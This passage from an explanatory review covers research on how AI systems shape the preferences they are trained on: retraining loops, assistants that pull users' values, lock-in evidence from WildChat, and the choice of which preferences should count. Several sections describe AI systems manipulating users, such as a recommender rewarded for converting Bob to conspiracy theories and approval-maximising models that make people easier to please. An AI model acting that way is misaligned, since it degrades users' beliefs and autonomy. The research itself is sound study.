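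Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a general version of this result. He divides an outcome into a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. For example, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on the video's quality, which is the stable signal. But a platform also displays a video more prominently if it predicts a long watch time, which makes people watch it longer. Two consecutive retrainings are enough to separate the two parts, even if the loop is far from settling.

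The method requires everything else to stay the same between rounds. Suppose a news story about flattering chatbots lowers the second answer from 7 to 6.5. The developer would then infer that each point of praise adds only a quarter of a point, and estimate the original preference at 5 instead of 4. Hardt acknowledges that the calculation no longer isolates the model's influence if the signal or the strength of the influence changes over time.

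His main result concerns influence so strong that ordinary retraining would run out of control. If each point of praise made people want 1.5 points more, the developer would soon reach the top of the scale. Hardt adds a penalty δ for large predictions, which gives the rule

next prediction = (signal + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

where b is the strength of the model's influence. The predictions settle if b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty works however strong the influence is. They settle at the signal divided by (1 + δ − b). If b is the same for every video, one that is twice as good ends up with a prediction twice as high.

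Predictions may not stay proportional to quality if influence varies between videos. Suppose δ = 1 and there are two videos, one of quality 2 that people watch for the same time wherever it appears (b = 0), and one of quality 1 that gains a lot of watch time from a prominent place (b = 1.5). The predictions settle at 1 for the better video and 2 for the worse one. Hardt's equations allow for this case, and he notes that the result need not align with the signal. A developer retraining on surveys could have the same problem if, for example, people's views on tone are easier to influence than their views on honesty.

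Hardt's stable signal resembles a deep parameter because he assumes it doesn't depend on what the institution does. This assumption is plausible for the quality of a video, but less so for opinions about chatbots, which people may have formed largely by using them.

Other recent papers make stable points easier to reach or measure. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a developer can reach stability by retraining repeatedly and then choosing at random among the models from all the rounds. This requires no assumptions about how the data respond, but the error must still curve strongly enough. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops methods for estimating the stable point from samples and measuring the uncertainty of that estimate. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* studies whether prediction ranges remain reliable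 at the stable point. In the praise example, such methods would help the developer find the 8 but would give it no reason to prefer 8 to 4.

### An assistant that holds on to old values

Personal assistants could influence their users in a different way. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe an assistant that keeps a record of its user's values, updates it continually and pulls the user back towards it. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, the model for a single value is

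next M = M + λ × (V − M)

next V = V + α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

V is the user's current value, M is the assistant's record of it, and E is the value that would best suit the user's circumstances. The assistant learns at rate λ, the user adapts to circumstances at rate w, and α is the strength of the assistant's pull. When M lags behind V, someone who has begun to care less about work may keep getting career advice suited to what they cared about last year.

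Suppose V and M are both 0 when circumstances change to favour a value of 1. With both learning rates at 0.1 and a pull of 0.3, the first three steps are:

| Step | User's value without the assistant | User's value with the assistant | Assistant's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

If circumstances then stay the same, the assistant only delays the change. Its record eventually catches up with the user, the pull disappears and V reaches 1. V takes about 100 steps to get nine tenths of the way there, compared with 22 without the assistant.

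If circumstances keep changing at a steady speed, the user never catches up. The user's lag settles at

speed × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With the values above, the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 10 without the pull. The gap between the user and the assistant's record is only the speed divided by λ, or 10 steps' worth of change, whatever the value of α. A developer who checks how well assistants match their users would therefore get the same result for a strong pull as for a weak one. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because users keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them while both fall behind.

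Measuring more often helps in this model. If the assistant learns at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the user's lag falls from 40 steps to 16. Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid updates could cause oscillations in practice. They also suggest weakening the pull when the user's values are far from the ones that suit the circumstances. To do that, the developer would have to know E, and it is much harder to find out which values would serve people best than which ones they hold.

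The delay could also spread to institutions. In an extension of the model, social conditions move towards the values people currently hold. At a rate of 0.1, this makes society change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, or a fifth of that speed with the assistant's pull. Slower change isn't always worse, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social process can be a moral necessity.

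They also simulated 1,000 users with 60 values each, and found that users with a stronger pull took longer to recover from a sudden change in circumstances. But the simulations assume the pull, so they are not evidence that real assistants have one. The shift towards achievement and power in the 200-person experiment was a different kind of influence.

### Evidence for lock-in

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of a feedback loop in real conversations. They worry that language models learn opinions from people and repeat them back, and that people take the repetition as independent support. They call it "lock-in" when one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

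They first show how this could happen in a mathematical model. Many users and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes private observations and also learns the AI's estimate, which the AI has formed from the users' own estimates. Users don't realise this, so they count their earlier opinions twice. The outcome depends on

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

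where a trust of 1 means treating another's estimate as equally reliable to one's own. Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old opinions by this number. At 1.1, their weight grows by 10 per cent each time and eventually swamps the new observations, which arrive at a steady rate. The group then becomes certain of a false answer. Below 1, the echoes fade and the group finds the truth.

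With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if both kinds of trust are just above 0.1, which seems easy to meet. Qiu and colleagues point out that this may not hold in larger groups, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the number of opinions grows. The users in the model never learn how the AI forms its estimate. With rational expectations, they would know that the AI was partly repeating their own views and would discount it. The result therefore depends on people failing to adapt to the institution's rule, unlike Lucas's argument, which assumes that they do adapt.

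Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to simulate 100 people with opinions on four questions from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline would benefit young people. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can remove disagreement, but the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence.

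The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a separate website. They took place over a year in 2023 and 2024, so they are evidence about models that OpenAI has since replaced. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the diversity of those about morality, politics and religion.

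Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. A general narrowing of ideas would have shown up in both groups. The evidence was more consistent around the website's three switches to a newer version of a model, when the trend in variety turned downwards each time on the main measure.

Qiu and colleagues reasoned that most other influences change smoothly, so the new version probably caused any sudden bend in the trend. They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, allowing for differences between them. All six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

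Even if the new versions caused the drops, the feedback loop may not be the reason. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent training data. If it is better at one kind of task, people may keep using it for that task and write about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. A developer could separate the explanations by training two versions that differ only in whether their training data includes recent user data, then assigning them to users at random.

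### Which preferences should count

Even a developer who measured the loop perfectly would still have to decide whether to follow the answers people gave before the model changed them or after. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot respect both her earlier wishes and her present ones.

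The problem is harder when the assistant caused the change. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this and would rate the first exposure at −100. Once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure at +100. A developer who trains the system to maximise the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each exposure will reward it for converting him, because the total is positive after three exposures.

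Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he later stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

The two options correspond roughly to the choice between repeating a survey and relying on an old one. A developer who relies on one survey for years holds people to their earlier preferences, while one who keeps measuring follows their current preferences, including any that its own models have produced. Simply retraining on the latest answers gives the developer no reason to change those answers deliberately, although it may do so by accident, as in the praise example. The risk of changing them is greater if the developer trains a model to maximise approval over many rounds, since the model can then score well by making people easier to please.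 Similarly, the optimal model in the coin example had a lower error than the stable one because it changed the coins, so the stable version may be safer for a model of people's values.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which preferences should count. Each either led to influence that people might not want or made the system so cautious that it would often do nothing. They also argue that mathematics alone is not enough to determine which influence is acceptable. A music teacher whose pupil hates practising at first and later loves it fits the same pattern as the system that converts Bob, yet most people would approve of the teacher.

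Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose limits on how they do it. An acceptable system would:

- avoid setting people's short-term wants against their longer-term values
- lead to results that people still endorse afterwards
- keep changes in preferences below a limit on their size and speed
- avoid making people's factual beliefs less accurate
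- keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want

Bob endorses his conversion once it has happened, so later endorsement isn't enough by itself. The limit on influence would catch his case, but it requires a baseline, an estimate of how his preferences would have developed under some other system. That estimate is a policy counterfactual for one person's values. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, and could be minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor in education. They also note that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence, where changing the person's preferences may restore their freedom to choose.

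Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, and they have not tested the proposal on a working system. They acknowledge that each choice involves a judgement about which changes are improvements. In the praise example, a developer could estimate the baseline of 4 by surveying people who don't use chatbots. Those people aren't used to the model's praise, but they also don't know whether it would help them. If users can explain how the extra praise keeps them working at something difficult, the developer has a reason to give weight to their 8. If the praise has mainly made them worse at judging their own work, the developer has a better reason to use the 4.
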